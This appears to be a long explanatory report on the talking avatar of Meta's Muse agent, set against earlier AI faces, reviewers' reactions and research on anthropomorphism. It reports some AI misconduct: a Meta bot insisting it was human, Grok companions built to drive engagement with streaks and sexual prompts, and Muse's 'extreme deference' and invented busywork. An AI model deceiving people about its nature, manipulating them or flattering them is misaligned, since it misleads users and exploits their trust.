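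None of the results Wheatley lists includes Muse. One likely reason is that Muse is harder for outside laboratories to test. Google sells its voice models to developers, so a laboratory can connect one to a test and run it thousands of times. Meta announced Muse Realtime Voice only as part of the Muse app, where a tester would have to make the calls one by one. These tests also score speech and completed tasks, so they would miss whatever the avatar contributes. Measuring that would require giving people the same assistant with the face on and off, which Muse's display settings would make quite easy.

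It's also unclear how Muse compares with Meta's earlier work on conversation. The separate Meta AI app has had an optional full-duplex demo, so Meta has some experience with the technique, whether or not Muse uses it.

### Why the others have no face

OpenAI explains at length in its launch post why GPT-Live listens while it talks, but gives no reason for leaving out a face. The closest it came was at a press briefing, where it said it was not presenting the new voice mode as an AI companion, according to Quartz. A face would make that position harder to maintain. But an assistant can seem quite human without one. OpenAI advertises GPT-Live as feeling much more like a real conversation, and its product lead for voice, Atty Eleti, described talking to it for 30 to 40 minutes on walks.

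Google treats the look of Gemini as a matter of style. Its 2026 redesign, Neural Expressive, has "fluid animations, vibrant colors" and vibration in response to touch. In its description, Google calls this a design language for the AI era but doesn't explain why moving colours should suit an AI better than a face.

Leaving out a face has practical advantages. ChatGPT Voice keeps going when the phone is locked and works through a car's dashboard, where an animated character would be useless or dangerous. Animating a face also uses computing power for every second of a call. The Batch, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI intended to unveil a portable smart speaker before the end of 2026 that relies entirely on GPT-Live and has no screen to show a face.

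## Was Meta the first to give an AI assistant a face?

Meta was not the first to give an AI assistant a face. Companion apps had animated characters years before Muse, xAI added talking ones to Grok in July 2025, and Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant a face that October. Muse can look like a first because ChatGPT, Claude and the other assistants compared above have no face. Meta's claim to novelty depends on what the software behind the face can do.

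### Companion apps and a character in a jar

In 2016 the Japanese company Gatebox began taking orders for a glass cylinder containing a small projection of an anime character named Azuma Hikari, who chatted with the owner and could switch on the lights. The device was expensive and sold in small numbers, but it already combined a talking character with some ability to carry out tasks.

Replika reached far more people. The app opened to the public in 2017 and gives each user one AI friend. Since 2020 that friend has had a 3D human body, which the user designs. Users can also talk to it by voice. Like a video game character, it uses ready-made movements, so its gestures don't follow each sentence as closely as a generated face can. Users earn virtual currency by coming back and chatting, and can spend it on clothes and personality traits.

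Character.AI, which opened in 2022, lets users invent characters and talk to those made by others. It added voice calls in June 2024, but callers saw only a still picture of the character. The company's live video system, which Low and Wang described in 2025, could animate a character during a call, but it was research and not a standard part of the app. Both apps were still running in early 2026, and Character.AI had by then closed its open-ended chats to under-18s.

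### Meta's earlier characters

Meta announced its first AI characters in September 2023. According to *Facebook’s Generative Facelift*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, people could chat on Meta's apps with Dungeon Master, who had Snoop Dogg's face; Bru, a sports enthusiast who looked like Tom Brady; or Amber, a detective who looked like Paris Hilton. Other characters, including a mother, a career coach and a space alien, had unfamiliar faces.

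The article called the celebrity faces "an intriguing solution" to the risk that users would think they were talking to a real person. Users know that Snoop Dogg is not answering their messages, and the bot's different name makes that clearer. Bots with unfamiliar faces lacked these clues, and at least one insisted that it was human.

Meta withdrew the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after launch. It had reportedly paid some of the stars millions of dollars. In January 2025 it deleted the remaining characters it had made itself, after people found their Instagram profiles and objected, especially to Liv, a bot Meta had presented as a Black queer mother.

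By then Meta had moved on to characters made by users. AI Studio, which it opened in the US in July 2024, let people create a chatbot with a name, a personality and a picture, and let creators make one that answered fans on their behalf. At Connect that September, two years before he talked to Agrippa, Zuckerberg held a live video conversation on stage with an AI double of the creator Don Allen Stevenson III.

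At the same event, Meta gave its general assistant the voices of Judi Dench, John Cena and other actors, without their faces. Meta had also tried celebrity faces that people typed to. Muse combines a voice with a face and doesn't use celebrities.

### Grok's flirtatious companions

xAI launched its companions on 14 July 2025 with two characters, Ani and Rudi. Ani is a young blonde woman drawn in the style of anime. Rudi is a red panda in a hoodie who tells bedtime stories, and his alter ego, Bad Rudi, insults the user. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* reported that the feature was for paying subscribers, while Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found it free in the iPhone app. Either xAI widened access quickly or the first announcement was incomplete.

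The characters move while they talk. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes a description generated by Grok's chatbot, which calls them "interactive 3D animated AI personas" that "react with movements, expressions". Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own features, but the Tom's Guide reviewer also found a moving avatar, an emotional voice and a better grasp of conversational cues than earlier products of this kind had.

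Replika had offered both animation and voice for about five years when Grok launched its companions. Even so, The Independent's *Musk’s AI launches two animated ‘companions’* said that having both set Grok's companions apart from other AI chat applications, and people might now make the same sort of claim for Muse. Grok's version was probably livelier, and it reached people who had downloaded a general assistant and would never have looked for a companion app.

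xAI built the companions to keep people coming back. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a product review by an American organisation that advises parents, describes a relationship level that rises as the user spends time with a companion and does things it "likes". Keeping up a "streak" of regular use unlocks clothing for the character. The app also sends notifications inviting the user back, sometimes into a sexual scenario, and full access costs money. The review's main subject is the danger to teenagers, but these mechanics affect adults too.

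In July 2026, a guide to Grok from the online course provider Coursera still listed Ani, Rudi and a third companion, Valentine, as features.

### Microsoft's blob and its human portraits

Microsoft had tried to give software a face long before Meta. Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered unwanted help in Office from the late 1990s, became a byword for annoying assistants. Microsoft anticipated the comparison when it introduced a new character, Mico, on 23 October 2025. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft vice-president, told The Verge that "Clippy walked so that we could run," and tapping Mico enough times turned it into Clippy.

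A year before Muse Voice, Microsoft added an expressive cartoon listener called Mico to Copilot, its general-purpose assistant for the public. Mico is a soft, floating blob with a simple face. It appears by default in Copilot's voice mode, first in the United States, and users can switch it off. Like Muse's avatar, it reacts while the user is talking. "When you talk about something sad, you can see Mico's face change," Andreou told the Associated Press. It also changes colour and dances about when the conversation is cheerful.

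Portraits, an experiment that Microsoft began a few weeks before Mico, was closer to a video call with a person. Users chose from 40 human faces, deliberately not quite photographic, which moved their lips and changed expression as Copilot talked. Microsoft restricted the test to adults in the US, Britain and Canada, set a daily time limit, and did not promise to make the feature permanent. TestingCatalog's *Google tests Agentspace Live feature for Gemini Enterprise* used Portraits as its example of the kind of visual feature that Google had not confirmed for its own business assistant.

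Portraits uses technology from VASA-1, a Microsoft research model that animates a single photograph to match recorded speech. In April 2024 it could produce 40 frames a second at 512 by 512 pixels, slightly more pixels per second than Muse produces. Microsoft said then that it would not release a product until it was sure people would use the technology responsibly. So Meta was not the first to develop the basic technique either, though running a research demonstration on one good graphics card is much easier than running a public service.

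### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman ran Microsoft's consumer AI when it introduced both faces. In August 2025, two months before Mico, he stated his position in the title of an essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*.

Suleyman accepts that there is no evidence that today's AI is conscious, but he worries about AI that seems conscious. He lists what a developer would need to build it: fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have experiences, a consistent sense of self, apparent motives, and the ability to set goals and act on them. He argues that developers already have most of these and could combine them within two or three years. Many people would then believe the AI was conscious, he predicts, and some would campaign for its rights. He thinks this would damage users' grip on reality and distract society from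 the welfare of people and animals. He therefore argues that developers should make AI that presents itself only as AI and doesn't claim feelings such as shame or jealousy.

The list does not include a face, so Microsoft can defend Mico without contradicting Suleyman. Mico is a cartoon blob that people are unlikely to mistake for a person, and it can look sad without claiming to suffer. Ani, which xAI wrote to be possessive, is a much clearer example of what he opposes. In October 2025 Suleyman criticised companies whose avatars were heading towards erotica and said Microsoft would not offer it.

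Still, the defence has some weaknesses. A sad expression in response to a sad story implies a feeling, even if Copilot never says it has one. Microsoft also added better memory and a warmer personality in the same release as Mico. In July, Suleyman had told interviewers that Copilot would have a lasting identity and that "it will have a room that it lives in, and it will age." It is hard to see what ageing would do for the user except make Copilot seem more like a person. Portraits also used human faces, which seems inconsistent with an argument against building AI "to be a person."

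The essay also describes Muse better than it does most of the products here. Muse has memory, takes initiative and pursues goals over several days, and its user can now give it a human face. Whether it claims to have feelings depends on how Meta trained it and what the user asks it to be.

### Google's face for businesses

Google released Live Avatar on 24 September 2026, the second day of the Connect event at which Meta previewed Muse's avatar. Live Avatar generates video of a character whose lips and expressions match the voice of Gemini 3.8 Live. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) describes the addition as "near real-time visual presence".

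It can also carry out tasks during the conversation. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* (McNeal, 2026) gives the example of a guest who asks the avatar to check them into a hotel and keeps talking about something else while it does so. The avatar can put information on the screen and switch between 97 languages. In a demonstration that gen-ai.news (2026) mentions in *Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar gives Google's AI a face*, the lips stayed in time with both English and Japanese, which is difficult because the two languages use different mouth shapes.

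Google sells Live Avatar only to businesses that subscribe to Gemini Enterprise, and suggests customer service and "interactive walkthroughs" as uses. The avatar therefore works for the business, while Muse works for the person talking to it. A hotel's avatar has access to the hotel's booking system and talks to a guest for a few minutes, whereas Muse has access to its user's inbox and may work for that user for years. The hotel guest has less to lose from a misunderstanding and much less time to become attached to the face.

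### Human or cartoon, and who decides

| Product | Figure | While talking | Who chooses it | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 3D human | Ready-made gestures | User designs it | Public; 3D figure since 2020 |
| Character.AI | Any picture | Still picture on voice calls | Users create characters | Public; calls since June 2024 |
| Grok companions | Anime characters, red panda | Movement and expressions | User picks from xAI's set | Since July 2025; still listed in July 2026 |
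| Copilot Portraits | Stylised human faces | Lip-sync and expressions | User picks from 40 | Experiment for adults, autumn 2025 |
| Copilot's Mico | Blob with a face | Reacts as it listens and talks | Microsoft | Public since October 2025 |
| Gemini Live Avatar | Animated persona | Lip-sync and expressions | Google and its business customers | Businesses only, since September 2026 |
| Muse Voice | Cartoon by default; can be human or animal | Reacts as it listens and talks | User | US public since November 2026 |

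A company that chooses its assistant's appearance can avoid designs likely to cause problems. Microsoft made Mico a blob, which is hard to fall in love with or mistake for a colleague. Meta was similarly cautious with Jolly, Muse's default cartoon, but let users replace it. A user can presumably create something like Ani by describing her, within whatever limits Meta enforces. The default therefore shows Meta's intentions, but not which avatars people will actually use.

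A cartoon avatar doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as Grok's Ani and Bad Rudi show. The personality and the incentives probably matter more than the drawing style, and in those respects Muse is closer to Mico than to Grok. Meta's launch material describes no relationship levels, streaks or outfits to unlock.

Microsoft emphasized this difference. "We're not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time," Suleyman wrote when Mico came out. Meta said nothing similar in its announcement of Muse Voice. But an agent doesn't need streaks to bring people back. Muse can start a conversation because a bill is due or a flight has changed, and the user has a good reason to answer.

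### What was new about Muse

Meta's avatar is new because it puts a live face on an agent with wide access to its user's affairs. gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars, email addresses, and Mac control* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder, says that several companies had explored faces, but Meta attached one to an agent that also manages email and files. In the same round of updates at Connect, Meta gave Muse the avatar, its own email address, and the ability to operate a Mac.

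xAI had both halves and kept them apart. On 3 September 2026, five days before Muse launched, the company, now called SpaceXAI, published *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), an account of an agent that works without waiting for a prompt. Its sample screen looks like a messaging app full of colleagues. "Luke" reports that the inbox is down to three emails and two need a reply, while another bot has collected 14 receipts and is missing one from Uber. They have human names, but they work through text. Ani has the face, and nothing in the coverage of her suggests that she can do anybody's expenses.

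Microsoft is harder to rule out, because its Copilot brand had an expressive face, access to email and some ability to buy things well before Muse existed. From April 2025 Copilot could carry out some tasks on partner websites, such as booking a table or sending flowers. The release that introduced Mico also let users connect Gmail and Outlook so that Copilot could search their mail. In February 2026 Microsoft began a preview of Copilot Tasks, an agent with its own browser in the cloud. But Mico belonged to the voice mode, the email connection was for searching mail rather than sending it, and Microsoft at first opened Tasks only to a small group of testers.

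Hobbyists could also build something similar. Open-LLM-VTuber, a free program, gives a language model a voice and an animated cartoon face on the user's own computer, and patient users can connect the model to other software. Setting this up takes much more work than opening a phone app.

Muse therefore appears to be the first agent open to the general public that combines a live, talking face with the power to send email and spend money. Without a user count from Meta, the evidence shows only that Muse is available to the public, not how many people use it. If users of Microsoft's Copilot could complete a purchase or send a message with Mico on the screen before November 2026, Meta was first only in giving its agent broader access.

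## How did reviewers and commentators respond to the avatar?

Early users who posted about Muse's talking avatar mostly liked it, and many of its harshest critics wrote before the public could try it. Meta showed the avatar at Connect in late September and spent the following days promoting Jolly, the default cartoon character. Most of the columns date from then or soon after. American users couldn't call Muse until 5 November, so the columnists could judge Meta and whether Jolly looked childish, but not whether it was good to talk to.

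### What people found when they called

Jay Peters tested the avatar for The Verge. It replied quickly, with some pauses, and he found it "a little uncanny". Gangwar called the feature useful in an Android Authority news report, but that opinion was not based on a test of the calls.

智东西 gathered users' posts from X about twelve hours after Meta's announcement and found much praise for how entertaining the calls were. One user asked Donna, a red-haired cartoon woman, to explain the voice feature, then interrupted to ask which button started it. Donna told him there was no need to apologise and continued with the instructions, and he said the exchange felt natural despite the interruption. Another user, replying to Zuckerberg's launch post, liked the range of voices, thought the avatar kept in time with the speech, and noticed that Muse didn't seem to mistake background noise for a person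 repeating what it had just said.

The least satisfied user in the article was also the most experienced, and reported using voice every day, sometimes for more than an hour at a stretch. This user found that Muse often repeated itself after an interruption and sometimes cut in before they had finished a sentence. These comments came within twelve hours of the feature's release, so the user probably had early access. If so, the complaint deserves more weight than the compliments, because an occasional fault in an hour-long conversation may never appear in a two-minute clip.

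The repeated answers have a plausible technical cause. A voice system can generate speech faster than the user hears it, so when someone interrupts, the system may already have produced the rest of its reply and has to work out which words the person heard. If it gets this wrong, it will repeat itself or skip something. The avatar can't fix that, and an attentive-looking face might make the repetition more irritating.

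All of this evidence is weak. The handful of people who post recordings of a new product on its first day tend to be enthusiasts, and their posts don't show how many users tried a call and went back to typing.

### Too cute, or not cute enough

Complaints about taste began almost at once. On 25 September, the design magazine Creative Bloq published *Meta’s new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised* (Fear, 2026), under the line "The 'superintelligence' invasion never looked so cute." WIRED raised a related objection the next day, in an article that the news aggregator ClawBeat listed as *Meta’s Muse Is Adults-Only. Why Does It Look Like a Kids’ Toy?* (2026).

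Jolly is fuzzy, with rosy cheeks. Dellinger (2026) wrote in the Gizmodo column *Don't Believe His Lies* that it looked like a Labubu doll altered just enough to avoid a copyright lawsuit. Labubus are furry, toothy collectible dolls, and many of their buyers are adults, which weakens the idea that a figure like this must be meant for children. Fear's complaint still stands, because an adult can like such dolls and still resent being offered one to manage their inbox.

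Meta's staff confused matters further by promoting the character with suggestive jokes, an odd choice for something that people already think looks like a toy. Wang posted many of the memes himself. The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* mocked the campaign, and Dellinger thought some of the posts were far too sexual for no apparent reason.

"Childish" and "uncanny" are nearly opposite complaints. A designer can usually make a figure less uncanny by making it simpler and more cartoonish, but it will then look more like a toy. Making it more adult tends to mean making it more human, which again risks the uncanniness Peters described. Meta lets users replace Jolly with a person, a dog or no picture at all, which answers most complaints about taste. It doesn't quite answer Fear, whose article also carries the title "Meta's new AI avatar feels like a distraction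 from the bigger picture". Customizing the mascot is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks it is a distraction.

### Does a face help with errands?

One of the two practical arguments in Meta's November announcement is that people can think aloud "without worrying about the exact prompt". Someone planning a trip can start with a city they have always wanted to see and one meal to plan around, then work out the rest as they talk. This is a good argument for voice, since many people find it easier to ramble than to compose a request, but it gives no reason to add a visible avatar.

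Meta's other argument is that practising an interview, a presentation or a pitch feels more like the real thing when you hear a response and have to answer on the spot. A face could make the practice more realistic, because a candidate in a real interview has to keep talking while a stranger frowns. Much depends on the face, since a cartoon in a cowboy hat puts little pressure on the user, but someone who wanted to be nervous could presumably design a stern human. Meta offers no evidence that people do better after rehearsing with the avatar, or better than they would after rehearsing with the voice alone.

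The case is weaker for errands. The Verge's reviewer tried Muse in September, before it could talk, and turned it into a purple cat. According to AInauten's *Meta's Muse AI works and creeps me out*, a summary that takes its title from The Verge's headline, shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, and the worrying part was the data. The cat doesn't seem to have been what the reviewer found creepy, and it did the errands without a voice.

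OpenAI has given more practical reasons why an agent might need a character. On 29 September it introduced Dots, agents with optional cartoon figures that can wear berets, bow ties and glasses, though ChatGPT Voice still has no face. *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026), an article for Fortune, reports OpenAI's explanation that distinct names and looks help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and that animated cues let users see when an agent is working. Both are sensible uses of a picture, but someone with a single Muse hardly needs help telling agents apart, and a progress bar could do much of what the animated cues do. Meta didn't answer Fortune's questions about Jolly's design.

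Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and is a prominent critic of AI companies, told Sataua, "It's entirely marketing." He said the mascot existed to get into articles about how Meta had given AI a cute face. Fortune ran the article with that phrase in its headline. The mascot has worked as marketing. Spotify and GitHub drew their own versions of Jolly to announce that their services now connected to Muse. But a character that is good publicity can also be useful to the person talking to it.

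*Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Bell, 2026), published in the design magazine Wallpaper* on 28 November, describes the longest trial by a named reviewer in the coverage. Bell had spent "the past couple of weeks" with Muse and described it as a more anthropomorphic version of the AI assistant, whose chatty manner "disguises a multi-layered approach to helping get things done". He reported a general view that Muse could push its way into conversations, respond with "extreme deference" and invent busywork around tasks that hadn't existed before.

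Bell, writing in the British magazine Wallpaper*, was probably judging a typed Muse, because Meta had started the voice feature only in the US. Muse itself had only recently reached Britain, and *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (Manga, 2026) covered its launch there on 24 November. Bell criticised Muse's manner, which would matter even more on a call. For example, if Muse plays a hiring manager and defers to the candidate, the candidate gets poor interview practice.

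### A friendly face that asks for access

Bell objected mainly to the access Muse needed. He wrote that it had been "trying to get its virtual paws into my business", and that it might ask to see his inbox, calendar, messages, social media accounts and even some banking and shopping services. Others suspected that the cute face was meant to help it get that access. Il Post's *Non fatevi intenerire da queste mascotte pucciose* (2026) told Italian readers, in effect, not to go soft over the cutesy mascots, and noted that Meta and OpenAI had introduced them when their reputations were at a low. In *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (2026), a post on his own site, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee quoted The Wall Street Journal's view that the companies wanted their agents to seem "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy".

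Dellinger made the argument most fully, aiming it mainly at the Muse Charm, the keychain device Meta had unveiled the day before. He thinks few people need an agent that mostly buys things, because most people have little spare money and like to shop around, but many more would happily play with a cute digital pet. To do so, they would sign up for Muse and connect their accounts, then lose interest and forget to disconnect them. On this view, Meta gets what it wants when people give permission and never withdraw it, so it hardly needs anyone to use the agent. Meanwhile, people would get used to carrying a device that listens. Dellinger compares this with Meta's smart glasses, which have sold more than nine million pairs and made wearing a camera on the face fairly ordinary.

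Meta's promise to keep Muse's data out of its ad systems contradicts part of Dellinger's argument. If Meta keeps that promise, a forgotten account doesn't help it target ads. A forgotten account also earns nothing from subscriptions or commerce, which depend on people continuing to use Muse, so Dellinger is probably wrong that Meta doesn't mind whether they do.

Other parts of his argument are stronger. Someone who signed up to play with a pet is unlikely to look for the setting that stops Meta from training its models on their use of Muse. Time-limited permissions would protect a forgetful user only if that user had chosen a short one. The Next Web observed in September that Meta, which is making these promises, earns most of its money from knowing what people want before they say so. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things, but they have to trust Meta's account of what happens to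 the rest.

Apart from ads, Meta's business model gives it another reason to want a trusted face. Muse becomes more valuable to both the user and Meta as people let it handle more of their mail and money. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72 per cent of respondents said they wouldn't share card details, and only 31 per cent would hand their shopping to an AI agent even if it understood their taste. Fortune first reported those figures on 11 September, before Meta began its campaign for Jolly, so they show how reluctant people were beforehand but not whether a mascot changes that. Meta could test the effect by giving some new users an avatar and others a plain screen, then comparing the permissions they grant, but its announcement doesn't mention such a test.

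The November announcement doesn't mention advertising, recordings or privacy either, so callers have to rely on the general promises Meta made in September, before the public could talk to the avatar by voice. Meta could easily say whether it keeps call audio and whether it trains on it. Until it does, suspicion about its motives will be hard to dispel.

### Few experts, and mostly about the mascot

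Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, is one of very few academics who have commented on Muse's face by name. He told Sataua that when a character seems cute and friendly, consumers may infer that the agent is "approachable, safe, trustworthy, easy to use" before they have much experience of its work. They might also treat it less like software and more like a companion. He also saw an advantage in characters, since people would rather talk about their Roomba than their autonomous robotic vacuum.

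Joseph's point about trust is close to Dellinger's, but he doesn't accuse Meta. A sweet face could lead a user to the wrong conclusion even if Meta did not intend to exploit anyone's data. But this was his professional judgment about branding, not an experimental finding, and he gave it five weeks before the public could talk to the avatar. Research on whether faces change how much people trust a machine was done on other products and in laboratories.

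Child-safety campaigners were quicker to respond. Fairplay, an American group that opposes marketing to children, issued a statement on 30 September about Meta and OpenAI using "kids' mascots" for AI agents. On 13 November, TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported warnings from AI experts and children's digital safety campaigners that Muse and the Charm posed severe risks to children and teenagers. Meta describes Muse as a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over, but TechRadar objected that it looks like a customisable toy, which it considered especially troubling when combined with always-on microphones.

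The worry about microphones applies more to the Charm than to the phone app, where a call begins only when the user taps an icon. The worry about the toy-like design applies to both. These warnings were about Muse itself, unlike most expert comment on AI companions, but they dealt mainly with its appearance and the coming device, and much less with the experience of talking to the avatar. Another criticism that month, *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026), concerned sexual role-play in typed chats rather than the moving face.

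TechRadar published its warning before the Charm went on sale. Meta began selling it less than three weeks later, on 3 December, through Muse and in its own shops, as it announced in *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). Dellinger should soon find out whether people with no errands to delegate will buy one.

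## Does a face make people treat an AI more like a person?

Joseph suggests that people may trust a cute agent before they know how well it works, and researchers have tested similar claims since the 1990s. On average, a face makes people treat software slightly more like a person, and the effect appears more in what they say about the software than in what they do with it. None of the experiments described here used Muse. Many of them compared a talking face with plain text, so it is often hard to tell whether the face or the voice made the difference.

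### Manners towards machines

People can behave socially towards a computer without believing it is a person. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on 35 studies that recreated ordinary social situations with a computer, a television or a picture in place of a person. In one experiment, people who had just worked with a computer were kinder about its performance when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did. Reeves and Nass also found that people treat computers with female voices differently from those with male voices, and that a large face on a screen can invade a viewer's personal space.

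Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this behaviour mindless. A cue such as a voice triggers a lifelong social habit, and people follow it without asking whether a machine deserves it. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism could not explain their results, because participants were polite to the computer even though they knew it had no feelings.

Suppose a woman on a call asks Muse for a cheaper flight and it suggests one that leaves at 5:40 in the morning. She says, "Oh, thanks, that's great, is there maybe something a bit later?" On a travel website, she would have just scrolled past the same flight. She is polite to Muse even though she hasn't decided that it has feelings. But if politeness also makes it slightly awkward to decline Muse's offer to book, the habit could cost her money.

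Some people do go further and credit software with a mind. In *Psychological Review* in 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a theory of when this happens. In their account, people know more about human beings than about anything else, and they apply that knowledge to other things when something brings it to mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to *Are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article on Epley's research. If Muse's avatar raises its eyebrows when the woman mentions a lost passport, she may read them as concern, because that is what they would mean on a friend.

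The theory also predicts more anthropomorphism when people want to understand something and deal with it effectively. If Muse keeps suggesting afternoon flights, "it knows I hate mornings" is an easier explanation for a user than one about how a language model works. Users have more occasion to explain an agent's behavior this way than a chatbot's, because an agent acts while nobody is watching and they then have to work out why.

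The remaining factor is a lack of human connection. Someone who eats alone and calls Muse to talk during dinner has more reason to treat it as company than someone who eats with other people.

A face mainly works by reminding people of human beings. It can't make the user lonely, and it doesn't explain why Muse chose a particular flight. So the same avatar should affect some people a good deal and others hardly at all, a difference that experiments don't show when they report only an average.

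### Talking faces in the 1990s

Lee Sproull and colleagues ran the classic experiment in the mid-1990s. They had a computer interview people about themselves, either in text or through a talking face. People interviewed by the face attributed some personality traits to it, were more alert, and presented themselves in a better light. *Mediated Faces* (Donath, 2001) reports that people embellished little when answering the text version.

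People try to present themselves well in front of other people, so this is decent evidence of a social response. It doesn't isolate the effect of the face, because the talking version also had a voice. Interviews are also unusual, because almost anyone might worry about the impression they make in one.

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) surveyed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a human-like figure, and statistically combined the results of 25 of them. Adding a face explained about 2.5 per cent of the variance in the results, so nearly all the differences between people's scores came from something else.

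That figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Suppose one person is picked at random from those who used a version with a face, and another from those who used a version without one. If the groups are the same size and scores follow a bell curve, the person who saw the face would score higher about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the face had no effect.

Yee and colleagues also found significantly larger effects on questionnaire and interview answers than on behaviour, such as how well people did a task or how much they remembered. This difference matters a lot for an agent, because users may lose quite a bit by approving whatever it proposes, even if they don't care about its avatar. Finding Muse charming does no harm to a user who still reads every draft carefully.

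Adding a figure had a larger effect than animating it more realistically. The animated faces of 2007 were crude and couldn't react to a caller mid-sentence, so this may no longer be true. If it still is, a static picture would produce much of the effect of Muse's live animation.

### Avatars joined to language models

*Talking Surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2025) provides the most detailed recent comparison. Eighty people in the UK filled in a questionnaire about either their personality or their everyday mental slips, such as forgetting why they had walked into a room. After some of the questions, an AI interviewer asked them to say more. Half the participants typed to a chatbot, and the other half had a spoken conversation with a photorealistic avatar they had picked from six. The same language model ran both interviewers.

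| Measure (average) | Avatar with voice | Text chatbot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 29.3 | 14.3 | Yes |
| Seconds spent answering | 15.3 | 22.0 | Yes |
| Personal topics per answer | 1.68 | 1.32 | No |
| Naturalness, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.90 | No |
| Experience with the agent, out of 5 | 4.12 | 4.40 | No |

People gave the avatar answers twice as long as those given to the chatbot, which Krajcovic and colleagues take as a sign of greater engagement. But the averages work out to roughly 115 words a minute for the avatar group and 39 for the chatbot group, which is close to the ordinary difference between talking and typing. A voice with no face might have produced the same result, but the experiment didn't test one.

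The null results are more informative. Avatar users didn't call the conversation more natural than chatbot users did. One would expect them to if a lifelike face reliably made an AI seem more like a person, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. When asked which version they would choose, 35 of the 40 chatbot users wanted to stay with text. Of the 40 avatar users, 18 would have switched to text and 13 would have kept the avatar.

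*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that an avatar's expressions and gestures increase trust and make a conversation feel warmer and more natural, especially on sensitive subjects. In the paper's own qualitative study, ten people with training in psychology played young people talking to an AI supporter. A study this small can gather impressions but can't measure what a face adds.

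People's comments on avatars are mixed, often within the same group. Trainees in *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026) generally preferred a simulated patient with a face to a text version and found it more engaging, but one found its smiles at inappropriate moments jarring. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), which compared a talking figure with text in virtual reality, some users liked the feeling of talking to a human. Others were uncomfortable with the figure, or complained that they had to wait for it to finish speaking and couldn't read the answer themselves.

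*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes software that allows a cleaner test. The software puts an avatar beside a commercial voice assistant such as ChatGPT and moves the avatar's mouth in time with the assistant's speech. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a motionless one or a moving one, while keeping the assistant the same. Hamada and Gu had not yet measured any effects when they published the paper in November 2026.

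If people talk differently to a face, the assistant will answer differently, and the two groups will have different conversations. Their comparison, like any similar test of Muse, would then measure the avatar's whole effect, including those changes. Their avatar also responds only to the assistant's voice, so it can't nod while the user is speaking, and a test with it would miss the feature of Muse's face that Meta advertises most.

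An AI's manner may well matter more than its appearance. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy (apparent understanding of what the user thinks and feels) predicted both how human an AI seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not how human the AI seemed. In an experiment on flattery, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that a complimentary AI gave people a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with someone, than a neutral one did (4.10 against 3.56). A stronger sense of presence was associated with greater trust. A company could get a good part of the effect without a face by making its assistant warm.

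### Cartoons, dogs and nearly human faces

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply into unease when a robot looks almost but not quite human. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley, and it is what people usually mean when they call an avatar creepy.

There is good evidence that imperfect human likenesses put people off. Pooled experiments on distorted or imperfectly rendered faces and figures show effects of around one standard deviation, several times the effect Yee and colleagues found for adding a face at all. In the survey experiment by Krajcovic and colleagues, most people praised the avatar, but one complained of repetitive "weird nodding" and another wrote, "if I avoided looking at the screen, the conversation felt fairly natural". According to *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026),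 earlier research found the effect to be weaker in text and voice assistants. By adding a picture, Meta therefore takes on a risk that a plain voice mode largely avoids.

Why it happens is less clear. People tend to think of minds as having both agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Most will grant machines some agency but not experience. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reviews studies in which a computer unnerved people more when researchers described it as able to feel hunger and fear than when they described it as able only to plan and act. The computer looked the same in both cases, which suggests that its apparent feelings caused the unease. But a later analysis of many studies found that appearance often has the stronger effect, and that such descriptions hardly mattered once people could see the machine.

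Muse had agency in this sense from the start, since it makes plans and carries them out. The avatar adds signs of experience, such as looking worried about a missed flight. Experience is the part of a mind that people are least ready to accept in a machine, and some users will find the worried look touching while others find it creepy.

Jang and colleagues tested appearance and apparent feelings together by giving 193 Korean students a counselling session with an AI called Cure, shown either as a photograph of a woman or as a faceless robotic device. Cure gave objective information, recounted a painful experience it had heard about from someone else, or described that experience and the hurt as its own.

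Students rated the faceless device as more human-like than the photograph, on scales such as machine-like to human-like and artificial to lifelike. They also found it more authentic, at 3.86 against 3.40 on a seven-point scale. Appearance alone had no significant effect on trust, closeness or social presence.

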